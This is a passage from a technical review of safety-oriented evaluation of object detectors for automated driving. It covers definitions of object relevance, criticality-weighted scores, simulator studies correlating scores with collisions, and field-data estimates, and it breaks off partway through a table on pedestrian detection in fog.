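One way to find the values is to measure how people behave. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) did this for four of the situations in IEEE 2846. It used UniD, a set of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen with a speed limit of 50 km/h. The recordings last almost three hours and show 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A program treated each car in turn as the automated vehicle, looked for the four situations around it, and recorded the motion of the other road users. The largest value in each situation became the bound.

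For a car driving ahead, the program found 328 cases, and the hardest braking among them was 2.01 m/s². The vehicle in the stopped-car example brakes about this hard in normal driving, so the recordings evidently contain no emergency stops. If this bound were correct, a vehicle at 50 km/h would need a gap of only 6 m, using the other values from the example above. (The RSS formula gives zero, but it does not apply when the front car brakes more gently than the rear one.) If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap is 34 m. A detector could therefore miss every car between 6 m and 34 m away, and none of these misses would count as dangerous under the measured bound.

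The maximum observed in a few cases is weak evidence about rare behaviour. Even if the 328 cases are independent, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 110 further cases would exceed the bound. The figure for pedestrians walking ahead of a car comes from only three cases, so by the same calculation more than half of further cases could exceed it. Certad and colleagues acknowledge that three cases may not be representative.

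The problem is reversed for people crossing the road. The fastest of 1,464 pedestrian cases reached 8.24 m/s, or about 30 km/h. That might be a sprinting student, but a single tracking or labelling error could also produce such a maximum.

The choice matters because a pedestrian's top speed determines how far to the side a detector has to look. In the earlier example, an ordinary automated vehicle at 60 km/h has to react 1.64 s before impact. A pedestrian can then reach the vehicle's path from the following distances:

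| Assumed maximum speed of the pedestrian | Origin of the value | Distance from the vehicle's path |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | EU rule on crossing pedestrians | 2.3 m |
| 4.6 m/s | Jaywalkers, in literature that IEEE reviewed | 7.5 m |
| 8.2 m/s | Certad and colleagues | 13.5 m |
| 12.4 m/s | Running jaywalkers, in literature that IEEE reviewed | 20.3 m |

With the first value, most people on a wide pavement are irrelevant. The last value is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. With that value, almost all of them are relevant, and the detector would have to find people on the far side of a small square.

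### Relevance from the least a vehicle must do

RSS was written for planning, whereas Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, developed a method for testing perception. They observed that data sets already contain a definition of relevance that nobody argues for. Annotators leave out objects beyond a certain distance or below a certain size in the image, so failing to detect those objects cannot count as a miss.

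Mori and colleagues started from what the vehicle must do, because traffic law specifies a vehicle's actions much better than what it must perceive. German law requires a driver to be able to stop if the car in front suddenly brakes, and not to impede other traffic unnecessarily. The vehicle must perceive any object to which such a duty could apply. An object is therefore irrelevant only if, even in the worst case, it does not limit the vehicle's safe actions. The method requires no knowledge of the planner, so the result holds for any planner that meets the minimum duties.

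They applied this to motorways. They first sort pairs of vehicles by whether each is moving towards or away from the other, with a further case for merging in front of another vehicle, and give each case its own formula. For a car ahead that is driving away, the formula is the RSS safe distance with an allowance for vehicle size. Cars behind are also relevant, since the automated vehicle may not brake without reason or pull out in front of them. The same formula applies to them with the roles reversed.

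Mori and colleagues used much more cautious values than those in the RSS example. They assumed a reaction time of 1.5 s and guaranteed braking of 7 m/s². They also assumed that the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the limit for tyres on a dry road, and that the automated vehicle accelerates at the same rate until it reacts. For two cars at 20 m/s, the relevant distance is then about 109 m, not counting the size of the cars. More than half of this comes from the assumed acceleration, which takes the automated vehicle from 72 to 126 km/h in 1.5 s. If it accelerates at only 2 m/s², the distance is 50 m.

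The effect is even stronger for oncoming vehicles. The vehicle has to stop before the oncoming one reaches it, and the oncoming one is assumed to accelerate at 10 m/s² the whole time. (The printed formula is missing a square on the time in one term.) If both start at 20 m/s, the relevant distance is about 470 m, and the oncoming car would have accelerated to roughly 300 km/h by the time it arrives, which no ordinary car could do.

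On highD, drone recordings of German motorways, the relevant distances reached about 250 m for vehicles ahead and up to 400 m in the other cases. The recorded stretches are only about 420 m long. Mori and colleagues compared these distances with the 250 m sensor range of Cirrus, a data set made for long-range motorway perception. They concluded that the usual evaluation of detectors within a fixed circle does not suit motorways. That seems right whatever the exact values, because the relevant distance varies so much with speed and direction. It is less clear whether a detector needs to find cars 400 m away.

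### Testing a definition of relevance

Mori and colleagues found no established way to check whether a definition of relevance is correct, and sketched a method. *SURE-Val* (Storms, Mori and Peters, 2023) extended the definition to city streets and then carried out the check.

The extension covers intersections and parked obstacles. At an intersection, in the worst case, the vehicle turns into the path of another and must get up to speed before the other arrives. To pass an obstacle, the vehicle must move into the opposite lane, so it must detect oncoming traffic hundreds of metres away, well beyond the distance at which annotators label objects in most data sets. That traffic also matters only if the vehicle plans to pass, which the data sets do not record, so Storms and colleagues left this case out of their experiment.

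The check uses a neural network that predicts where a vehicle will drive, given the road users around it. The network learned from human driving, so Storms and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for a human driver. If they delete only irrelevant objects from its input, its predictions should be as accurate as before. Using nuScenes, a large set of city driving recordings, they ran the network ten times on each version of the input and used a statistical test to compare the distributions of prediction errors.

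| Objects deleted from the input | Share deleted | Change in the prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | Detected |
| Vehicles within 2 m of the line straight ahead and behind | 5% | Detected |
| Those that the definition calls irrelevant | 10% | None detected |

The first two rows contain deliberately bad definitions, and the second is a fairly demanding trial of the test. The test detected the loss of 5% of the objects when they were the important ones, but it did not detect the loss of twice as many when the definition had selected them. This is good evidence that the test can detect a gross error.

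The experiment is weaker evidence for the definition itself. The network considers only objects up to 80 m ahead, 20 m behind and 50 m to each side, so the experiment could not test any of the long distances that make the definition unusual. Storms and colleagues also used only one network and one data set, and call for data with more unusual and dangerous situations.

Another problem with the test is that it measures whether an object affects how the vehicle drives, whereas Storms and colleagues define an object as relevant if missing it could have serious consequences for safety. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) distinguishes these two meanings of relevance in the literature and adopts the first. The difference matters for a car driving steadily 52 m ahead, which barely influences what a driver does now but could be fatal to miss if it brakes hard. Such cars rarely brake hard in ordinary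 recordings, so a definition that wrongly left them out might well pass the test.

### Zones that contain every possible collision

RSS and the motorway formulas reduce driving to a few typical manoeuvres, mostly braking. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) object that this simplification can overlook a collision. Two cars side by side never touch if both brake and keep straight, so under a rule based on braking, the other car counts as harmless, even though the two would collide if they swerved towards each other.

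Topan and colleagues at NVIDIA call a zone complete if it contains every safety-critical object, and sound if it contains no others. They consider completeness indispensable because an incomplete zone leaves some dangerous misses out of the test. An unsound zone only makes the test stricter than necessary.

To obtain a complete zone, they use reachability analysis, which calculates every state that a system can get into from a given start. Let z be the joint state of the two vehicles (positions, headings and speeds), $u_E$ and $u_C$ the steering and acceleration of the automated vehicle and of the other one, f the equations of motion, and L the set of states in which the vehicles touch. With the collision window running from time t to time 0, the zone is

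$$S(t)=\{\bar z \mid \exists u_E,\ \exists u_C,\ \exists s\in[t,0]:\ z(t)=\bar z,\ \dot z=f(z,u_E,u_C),\ z(s)\in L\}$$

The other vehicle belongs in the zone if the two vehicles could drive in some way that leads to a collision within the time window. The calculation is slow, and each additional state variable makes it much slower. But engineers do it only once and store the result, so testers can look up each object quickly.

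Topan and colleagues let the automated vehicle steer towards a collision, although it would normally try to avoid one. They do this because their worked example concerns falsely reported vehicles, and an automated vehicle with faulty perception may well steer towards a vehicle that isn't there. In the example, the perception system must not report a nonexistent vehicle if this could make the automated vehicle brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 s, since the driver behind might run into it. The same mathematics can express other requirements, including ones for missed objects.

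Such zones grow quickly as the time window lengthens. If two vehicles have the same velocity and each can accelerate towards the other at 5 m/s², they can close a gap of 20 m in 2 s and 80 m in 4 s. Topan, Chen and colleagues (2023) concede in *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* that the original zones can become excessively large.

Their remedy is to restrict the movements considered for the automated vehicle instead of those considered for other drivers. The vehicle's software has usually already planned its next manoeuvre, such as a lane change or turn, so the zone needs to contain only the vehicles it could hit while carrying out that manoeuvre. For each possible moment of collision, the program checks whether the automated vehicle could still finish the manoeuvre in the time that remains. If not, the program discards the movement that led to the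 collision, because it was not part of the manoeuvre. For a lane change and a right-angle turn, the resulting zones were up to 76% smaller.

Other researchers had reduced the zones by assuming that other drivers stay in their lanes, keep their speed or brake in an emergency. Topan and colleagues reject these assumptions because they make the zone incomplete. Their own zone stays complete only while the vehicle carries out the planned manoeuvre. If the vehicle breaks off a lane change to avoid a cyclist, it may hit something that was never in the zone. Assuming that the vehicle follows its plan is still better, since engineers can specify what their own vehicle does and check afterwards whether it did so.

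Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, also restrict the automated vehicle. They use a map to confine it to its planned driving corridor and assume that it keeps a constant speed. They then calculate all the places that the vehicle and a pedestrian could reach, and look for the first moment at which the two sets overlap:

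$$TTC=\min\{\tau \mid R_{AV}(\tau)\cap R_{ped}(\tau)\neq\emptyset\}$$

TTC stands for time to collision, and $R_{AV}$ and $R_{ped}$ are the sets for the vehicle and the pedestrian. In their earlier work, a pedestrian was critical if the TTC was below a threshold. That rule could miss a pedestrian right next to a slow vehicle, because a slow vehicle reaches few places and the calculated TTC can therefore be long.

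To close the gap, Lyssenko and colleagues added distance and replaced the yes-or-no rule with a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\kappa=\tfrac{1}{3}(2\kappa_c+\kappa_d), \qquad \kappa_d = 1-\frac{d^2}{d_{max}^2}$$

The distance weight $\kappa_d$ falls from 1 beside the vehicle to 0 at the greatest distance considered, $d_{max}$. The collision weight $\kappa_c$ falls in the same way as the time to collision increases. A pedestrian directly beside a slow-moving vehicle gets at least a third of the full weight, however long the calculated time to collision. The weights are used to train detectors, so that a critical miss is penalized more than a harmless one. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also grades missed objects, but by how hard the vehicle would have to brake for them.

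Reachability analysis has a reputation for being cautious, but the analysis by Lyssenko and colleagues left out the most vulnerable people. They calculated the reachable places correctly but assumed constant speed, which is wrong for a vehicle about to pull away.

### Worst-case bounds or reasonable ones

If engineers assume that every road user will behave in the worst possible way, all these methods count nearly every object as relevant. In the experiment by Storms and colleagues, 90% of the objects remained, and a score that leaves out only 10% of them is not very different from plain recall. The same problem affects the two invented detectors. Detector A missed mostly parked cars, and detector B mostly pedestrians. With the values of Mori and colleagues, anything stationary within 108 m of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h is relevant. The parked cars were 50 m away and the pedestrians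 30 m, so all of them count, and both detectors score 0.90 again.

If engineers choose reasonable bounds instead, someone will eventually exceed them. The campus recordings are an extreme case, but someone will eventually exceed a bound of 6 m/s² or 8 m/s² too.

Mori and colleagues defend using the worst case. They deliberately include too many objects because this makes the perception requirements stricter and therefore safer. This works if the detector must find every relevant object, or must meet a separate pass mark for each situation, as in the stopped-car derivation. It fails if results are averaged across objects, because detections of many harmless objects can hide a few dangerous misses. And if the required range exceeds that of any available sensor, every detector fails and the test can't help anyone choose between them.

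Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would leave the choice of values to regulators. Every manufacturer would then test against the same values, and drivers would know what others may expect of them. This would also settle who is at fault when someone brakes harder than the limit, but it would not prevent the collision.

Topan and colleagues give probably the most convincing reply to the dilemma, although it avoids only part of it. They restrict only their own vehicle's behavior, so their zones still account for everything the other driver could physically do.

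Engineers can also treat a bound as an assumption that fails at a certain rate, and count the resulting crashes against the crash budget. IEEE's definition of reasonably foreseeable behaviour partly supports this approach, because it refers to a measurable rate of occurrence. Suppose that a car ahead brakes harder than 6 m/s² once in 100,000 km, or ten times per million km, and that the budget allows 0.2 crashes per million km from this cause. The bound of 6 m/s² is then acceptable if at most 2% of these events end in a crash. That may be realistic, because a crash also requires the vehicle to be near its minimum distance and to react as slowly as the model permits. But to show with 95% confidence that such braking occurs less than once in 100,000 km, engineers would need about 300,000 km of recorded driving behind other cars without a single case.

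## Experiments on datasets and in simulators: do safety-based scores predict safer driving?

Engineers can turn a rule for identifying dangerous misses into a test score. Researchers have proposed many safety-based scores, which count or weight errors by their consequences. Most experiments run several detectors on recorded scenes and compare the new score with recall or mAP. This can show that two scores differ, but to find out which one predicts crashes better, researchers have to use the detectors in a driving system, at least in a simulator, and count the collisions.

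### Weights for close and approaching objects

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, gave every object a criticality weight between 0 and 1. It depends on the object's distance from the vehicle, on how close the object will pass if both keep their present velocity, and on the time until it does:

$$\kappa = 1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

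The terms stand for distance ($\kappa_d$), passing distance ($\kappa_r$) and time ($\kappa_t$). Each falls from 1 and reaches 0 at a limit ($D_{max}$, $R_{max}$ or $T_{max}$), following the curve that Lyssenko and colleagues later used in their pedestrian weights. A single high term makes the whole weight high.

Safety-weighted recall is roughly the share of all objects' total weight that belongs to the objects the detector finds. But the formula weights found objects using the detector's own estimates of their position and speed, so a detector that places objects too close can offset some of its misses.

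Ceccarelli and Montecchi ran nine detectors on the cars in the nuScenes recordings and tried 1,500 combinations of the three limits. For each combination, they compared the ranking by weighted average precision with the ordinary ranking. The rankings differed for 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the car's true centre, and for 1,425 when the tolerance was 4 m. Some of these differences were swaps between detectors with nearly equal scores, such as the top two in one comparison, whose average precisions were 0.874 and 0.872. Because no detector was used to drive a car, the experiment did not test whether the weighted ranking predicts safer driving.

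The limits are safety assumptions, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi leave them to whoever builds the vehicle. The choice of limits can determine whether the score distinguishes the two invented detectors, which both have a recall of 0.90. Suppose the vehicle drives at 60 km/h, the parked cars stand 3 m to the side of its path, and the pedestrians are on course to be hit. With limits of 20 m, 20 m and 8 s, used in one of the published comparisons, a parked car has a weight of 0.997 and a pedestrian a weight of 1, so both detectors still score 0.90. With limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 s, a parked car's weight falls to 0.64, so detector A scores 0.91 and detector B scores 0.86.

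Because the formula assumes constant velocity, it sets $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$ to zero for a car ahead that drives at exactly the vehicle's speed, so only distance counts. With a $D_{max}$ of 20 m, missing such a car at 40 m carries no penalty, even though RSS required a gap of 56.5 m to the same car in the earlier example at 72 km/h.

### Adding the severity of a crash

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 conference paper that appeared online again in December 2025, bases its score on RSS distances and assumptions about injuries. The worst missed object in each frame determines a factor in the score, which is 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.5 for a risk of serious injury and 0 for a probable death. In one KITTI frame, a detector found five of nine objects with no false positives, but the score was zero because one of the missed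 objects was a cyclist within the safety distance.

Across the KITTI recordings, the detector Faster-RCNN had a much higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). Choosing a detector by mAP might therefore not improve safety. The safety score can also be high when a detector misses most objects. In a simulated rural scene, a third detector had a recall of only 14% but scored 0.79, which the scale classifies as "very good". It might have found the remaining objects in time as they came closer, but it did not control a vehicle in the experiment.

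Gamerdinger and colleagues consider the RSS distances unsuitable for critical situations. Their December 2025 score, EPSM, uses the time to collision instead. Criticality is close to 1 when a collision is one second away and close to 0 when it is four seconds away. EPSM multiplies criticality by a severity taken from accident statistics. For a pedestrian hit at 60 km/h, the underlying formula gives a probability of death of about 10% at age 30 and 60% at age 80, so testers also have to assume an age. The worst miss has a weight of 16 and the second worst a weight of 4. The result also includes a separate score for lane detection.

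One test of EPSM used 159 scenarios from the DeepAccident data set, each a collision between two vehicles. It used statistical models that miss objects with a set probability instead of neural networks. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.974, while the object part of EPSM averaged 0.697 and the combined EPSM score averaged 0.552. These scores measure different things, so the gap alone is little evidence that EPSM predicts safer driving.

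In a more informative scenario, the simulated detector misses a car that comes from the left and is about to hit the vehicle. Over 28 frames, EPSM's object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. EPSM therefore penalizes a dangerous miss, as its designers intended. But the collision is part of the data and happens whatever the detector reports, so this experiment cannot show that vehicles crash less when their detectors score better.

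### How hard the vehicle would have to brake

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, from March 2026, replaces abstract weights with a physical quantity. For a missed object that is standing still at distance R, a vehicle with speed v and reaction time t must brake at

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}$$

The full version allows for the object's own speed and acceleration. The maximum deceleration rate is the highest value reached while the object goes undetected, and the paper treats 4 m/s² or more as critical. With the paper's assumed reaction time of 0.3 s, a car travelling at 60 km/h would need to brake at 5.6 m/s² for an undetected pedestrian 30 m ahead, and at 3.1 m/s² for an undetected parked car in its lane 50 m ahead. Detector A has two critical misses and detector B has 90, so this score agrees with the intuitive judgement that A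 is safer.

For objects that do not exist, a second score multiplies the average unnecessary braking by its duration, which gives a loss of speed. The paper applied both to three combinations of detector and tracker on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, another set of driving recordings. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the critical thresholds. The results for cars were:

| | Recall | Critical missed cars | Total speed lost to false detections (m/s) |
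|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes: AB3DMOT | 0.70 | 696 | 60,242 |
| nuScenes: CenterPoint | 0.67 | 764 | 39,955 |
| nuScenes: BEVFusion | 0.60 | 919 | 4,723 |
| Argoverse 2: AB3DMOT | 0.54 | 2,024 | 5,315 |
| Argoverse 2: CenterPoint | 0.60 | 1,560 | 12,025 |
| Argoverse 2: BEVFusion | 0.56 | 1,827 | 1,780 |

On both data sets, ranking the systems by critical misses gives the same order as ranking them by plain recall, and the same is true for trucks. A team that cared only about missed objects would therefore have chosen the same system with either measure. The new scores are more useful for showing the trade-off between critical misses and unnecessary braking. On nuScenes, BEVFusion had the most critical misses but caused less than a tenth as much unnecessary braking as AB3DMOT.

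The count of critical misses is also inflated. About 90% of the missed cars counted as critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. The filter that selects possible collisions does not use a map, so it includes oncoming cars on the other side of the road. The paper recommends its scores for finding failures worth a closer look, not as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

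### Boxes that must not end too far away

A detector can also find an object but put it in the wrong place. For this case, *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) requires the predicted box, seen from the vehicle, to cover the whole object and be no farther away than the object. The planner should then react at least as safely as it would to the true position.

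They explicitly assume that the labels are perfect, the vehicle is a single point, and only the near sides of an object matter. They leave out the tracker, and concede that a wrong speed estimate can still cause a collision even when every box is close enough. A detector could also meet the requirement by placing all its boxes directly in front of the vehicle, which would then never move, so they use the requirement alongside accuracy scores.

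The resulting score, USC, is the product of two numbers. One is the share of the object's area in the image that the predicted box covers. The other falls below 1 if the near corners of the box are too far away. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, from April 2026, averages USC over all classes and combines it with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which itself combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed:

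$$\text{NDS-USC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{NDS} + \text{mean USC})$$

The paper compared nine models on nuScenes recordings. Camera-based models did better on USC than on ordinary measures of box accuracy, because USC hardly penalises boxes that are too large or too close. BEVFusion and the camera model PGD did well on the usual scores but less well on USC.

### Measuring errors by their effect on a planner

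All these scores contain assumptions that someone wrote down. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner decide which errors matter. They trained a neural network on nuScenes to predict where a car will be during the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it. To test a detector, they run the network once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The score, called PKL, is the difference between the two predictions:

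$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{KL}\Big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\Big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat o)\Big)$$

Here $o^*$ stands for the true objects, $\hat o$ for the detected ones and $x_{t+\Delta}$ for the car's future position. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, so a perfect detector has a PKL of zero.

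When Philion and colleagues deleted five cars from each scene, PKL rose more if the cars were close or fast, while NDS stayed about the same. PKL's greater sensitivity to these cars came from the driving data and was not programmed in.

They also asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses on 75 scenes (Storms and colleagues round this to 80%). PKL and NDS ranked the two sets differently in every scene, so 79% is not PKL's overall accuracy. The result is fairly good evidence that PKL matches people's intuition about danger better than NDS does. However, Philion and colleagues doubted that all the workers understood the task, and the experiment measured intuition rather than crashes.

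The main advantage of a planner-based score is that it can account for the road layout and the other traffic without anyone having to choose an $R_{max}$. If the same planner will control the vehicle, the score also reflects how that vehicle reacts to errors.

But the planner also relies on assumptions. Philion and colleagues assume that other road users do not react to the car within the four seconds, and their network covers only 60 m ahead. Storms and colleagues object that PKL is valid only for one planner, and prefer formal rules because they are easier to interpret. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which also proposes a planner-based score, acknowledges that testers may compare scores only if they come from the same planner, and that they must verify this planner first. A software update to the planner can thus change the score of an unchanged detector. If the planner tends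 to ignore cyclists, missing a cyclist will hardly affect the detector's score.

Written assumptions are a better basis for a safety argument than planner-based scores, because an engineer who disagrees with an assumed braking limit can find and change it. Planner-based scores seem most useful for finding dangerous errors that nobody thought to write a rule for.

### Sixteen detectors behind the same wheel

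The most direct evidence on collisions comes from Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one twice, after 36 and 72 hours. They then tested each of the 16 saved detectors on the same 36 routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with the same tracker, planner and controller. The simulator supplied the lane and traffic light information, so the detectors only had to find other road users.

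*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* reports a similar comparison from an earlier study by the same group. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with collisions in the two studies, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none:

| Detection score | Schreier and colleagues | *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (AP or mAP) | 0.903 | 0.699 |
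| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| AP with more weight on close objects | 0.955 | – |
| Mean USC | – | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.925 |
| Planner-based, average path difference | 0.770 | – |
| Planner-based, final path difference | 0.653 | – |

In both studies, detectors with better safety-based scores had fewer collisions, but so did detectors with better ordinary scores. In the first study, the ordinary scores predicted collisions nearly as well as the safety-based ones. That study had only 16 detectors, so the 95% confidence interval for average precision's correlation of 0.903 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, which includes the weighted version's 0.955. In the second study, USC alone was barely better than NDS (0.814 against 0.806), and most of the gain came from combining the two.

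Two features of the experiment by Schreier and colleagues probably raised all the correlations. Including half-trained detectors widened the range of detector quality, and large differences are easier to predict than small ones. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection scores from the same drives in which they counted the collisions, whereas a real test would use separate recordings. Weighting by closeness improved the prediction of collisions but worsened that of the overall driving score, which rewards completing the route.

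The weak result for the planner-based scores is surprising, because the planner that drove the car also produced the scores. Averaging may explain it: the scores average path differences over all frames, so many small, harmless deviations can outweigh a single dangerous one. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself, and they caution that another planner might give different results.

They recommend detection scores for rough comparisons, which take about four minutes per detector instead of three days of simulated driving. A safety argument needs much more than a rough comparison, because even a perfect correlation would only rank detectors, not show how high a score must be for an acceptable crash rate. The pass marks for the stopped car came from a calculation that included the tracker, the brakes and the speed limit.

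*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* also tries to convert a score into a number of crashes. It estimates that roadside sensors would reduce collisions involving automated traffic at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. The calculation multiplies the improvement in a safety-based score by an assumed correlation of 0.8 and by the ratio of two standard deviations. For collisions, it uses the standard deviation of a random yearly count, $\sqrt{5.48} = 2.3$, but this measures variation due to chance, which no detector can remove. The result also depends on the counting period. A two-year count would give a reduction of 2.0 collisions a year instead of 2.8. The estimate relies on strong assumptions, as the paper acknowledges, and should not be used as evidence of a safety benefit.

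In a closed-loop test from November 2026, *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) gives the planner hypothetical objects to find out where a detection would matter, and directs the detector accordingly. On 155 simulated routes, each driven three times, this method had the fewest unnecessary hard-braking events and the fewest failures to brake when necessary of all the perception systems compared. According to the paper, the experiment characterises braking behaviour, not driving safety.

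### Training a detector on the safety rules

Correlations don't show whether a better score causes safer driving. An experiment can test this by changing what a detector learns while keeping the rest of the vehicle the same. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, did this in CARLA with four formal rules that require the whole vehicle to avoid collisions, keep the RSS distance, brake only with reason and keep moving when the road is clear. Each rule has a score for how badly the vehicle violated it, which for a collision is the square of the vehicle's speed.

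Fan and colleagues trained one detector to match the ground truth, a second to reduce the violations, and a third to do both. Each learned from about 17 minutes of simulated driving in clear weather. They then drove on a different map, with these violation scores:

| Training goal | Clear: collisions | Clear: all rules | Fog: collisions | Fog: all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the ground truth | 42.8 | 105.6 | 303.6 | 479.3 |
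| Obey the rules | 25.1 | 76.5 | 47.4 | 129.4 |
| Both | 45.7 | 102.3 | 86.1 | 164.0 |

The detector trained on the rules did best, especially in fog, which was absent from its training data. In clear weather, it was correct for 84% of objects ahead in the car's own lane, compared with 54% for the detector trained on the ground truth. For other objects, it was correct for 58%, compared with 66% for the detector trained on the ground truth.

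This is some of the best evidence that system-level requirements can improve a detector, because the detectors were tested as part of a driving system. But the combined training hardly helped in clear weather, and the paper gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

The method also assumes that the controller would break no rule if perception were perfect. Fan and colleagues prove this only when the objects ahead in the lane stay the same from one time step to the next, so the proof doesn't cover a car that cuts in or a pedestrian who steps into the road. Even a perfect detector might not have prevented some of the violations.

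### Driving models without a list of objects

An end-to-end driving model is a single neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path or steering commands. It may not produce a list of detected objects, so its developers can object that a requirement for the perception component is pointless because there is no perception component to test.

They can apply a safety-based score to the planned path instead. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, studied one from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded traffic:

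$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

The factors NC and DAC reduce the score if the path causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, respectively. The other terms reward a safe time to collision, comfort and progress. The score still depends on safety assumptions, for example that all other road users follow their recorded paths for four seconds, whatever the vehicle does.

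Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight end-to-end models that other teams had tested both on NAVSIM and in closed-loop simulation. The rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.90 for PDMS, 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for the collision term. The driving score also penalises slow driving, so the low correlation does not mean that the collision term fails to predict collisions. SafeDrive, the most cautious model, had the best collision term but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. The collision terms also ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5.

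Other studies of end-to-end models are less encouraging. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of one model and found that versions with better collision scores on recorded traffic tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. The paper suggests this is because recorded road users do not react to the vehicle.

Scores that only measure how far a model departs from human driving have also predicted driving quality poorly. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the average error in predicting an expert's actions was very weakly related to driving quality, and proposed alternatives. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested two such alternatives on newer models and found correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, compared with 0.69 for the paper's own new score.

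Many end-to-end models do report detected objects as an intermediate result, and there is direct evidence that safety-based training helps these models. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* changed the detection training goal of one of them, SparseDrive, to give more weight to the parts of an object nearest the vehicle, and left the rest of the training unchanged. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate of the planned paths fell by almost 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. NDS, the ordinary score, also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team choosing by NDS would have rejected the safer version.

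This is a good answer to the claim that perception requirements have no place in end-to-end driving. But the paper measured the collision rate on nuScenes recordings, where the model never controlled a vehicle and other road users could not react to it. The *iPad* result shows that such a rate can be misleading, so the 30% figure still needs confirmation in a closed-loop test.

The objection still applies to models that report no objects, and partly to models like SparseDrive, whose planners may use internal signals that the reported boxes do not contain. Engineers can still write down assumptions about the road and other drivers, and split the crash probability into how often a situation occurs and how often the model mishandles it. But they cannot separate the detector's errors from the planner's. In the stopped-car example, the detector's measured miss rates stayed valid when another team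 changed the tracker, whereas any retraining of a single network means measuring everything again.

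## Evidence from operation: field data and accident investigations

Engineers make most safety assumptions before the vehicle is on the road. Once it is, they can count how often it encounters fog, pedestrians cross and the detector fails, and compare the counts with their assumptions. They can do this in shadow mode, where the detector processes live sensor data but doesn't control the vehicle, because its output goes to a log instead of the planner.

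*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate count of the results in such a log for each situation. Pooling them all into one failure rate is simpler but hides any difference between conditions, and for TaxiNet the difference between bright and dark images was large.

### One guarantee for each situation

A few features, such as rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night), can divide an operational design domain (ODD) into situations. Each combination of values is one situation, so these three features give eight. A component's contract can then state its assumptions as the probabilities that the vehicle is in each situation, and its guarantees as estimates of how often the component works correctly in each one.

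Every estimate consists of a belief b that the component works, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to one. After r successes and s failures in a situation,

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

This notation comes from subjective logic, an extension of probability theory that separates a lack of evidence from evidence of failure. The expected success rate is $b + a\,u$, where the base rate $a$ is the success rate engineers assume before they have any data. Herd and colleagues set it to 0.5.

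A vehicle cannot always determine which situation it is in. If it estimates an 80% chance of one situation and a 20% chance of another when the detector misses a pedestrian, the method adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's.

Herd and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with eight situations whose failure rates they had set. After 5,000 observations, the estimates were close to the true rates, though the rarest situations had the widest margins of error. This shows that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold.

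### A pedestrian detector in the fog

They then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large set of driving images with labels for weather and time of day. Each labelled person counted as one observation.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
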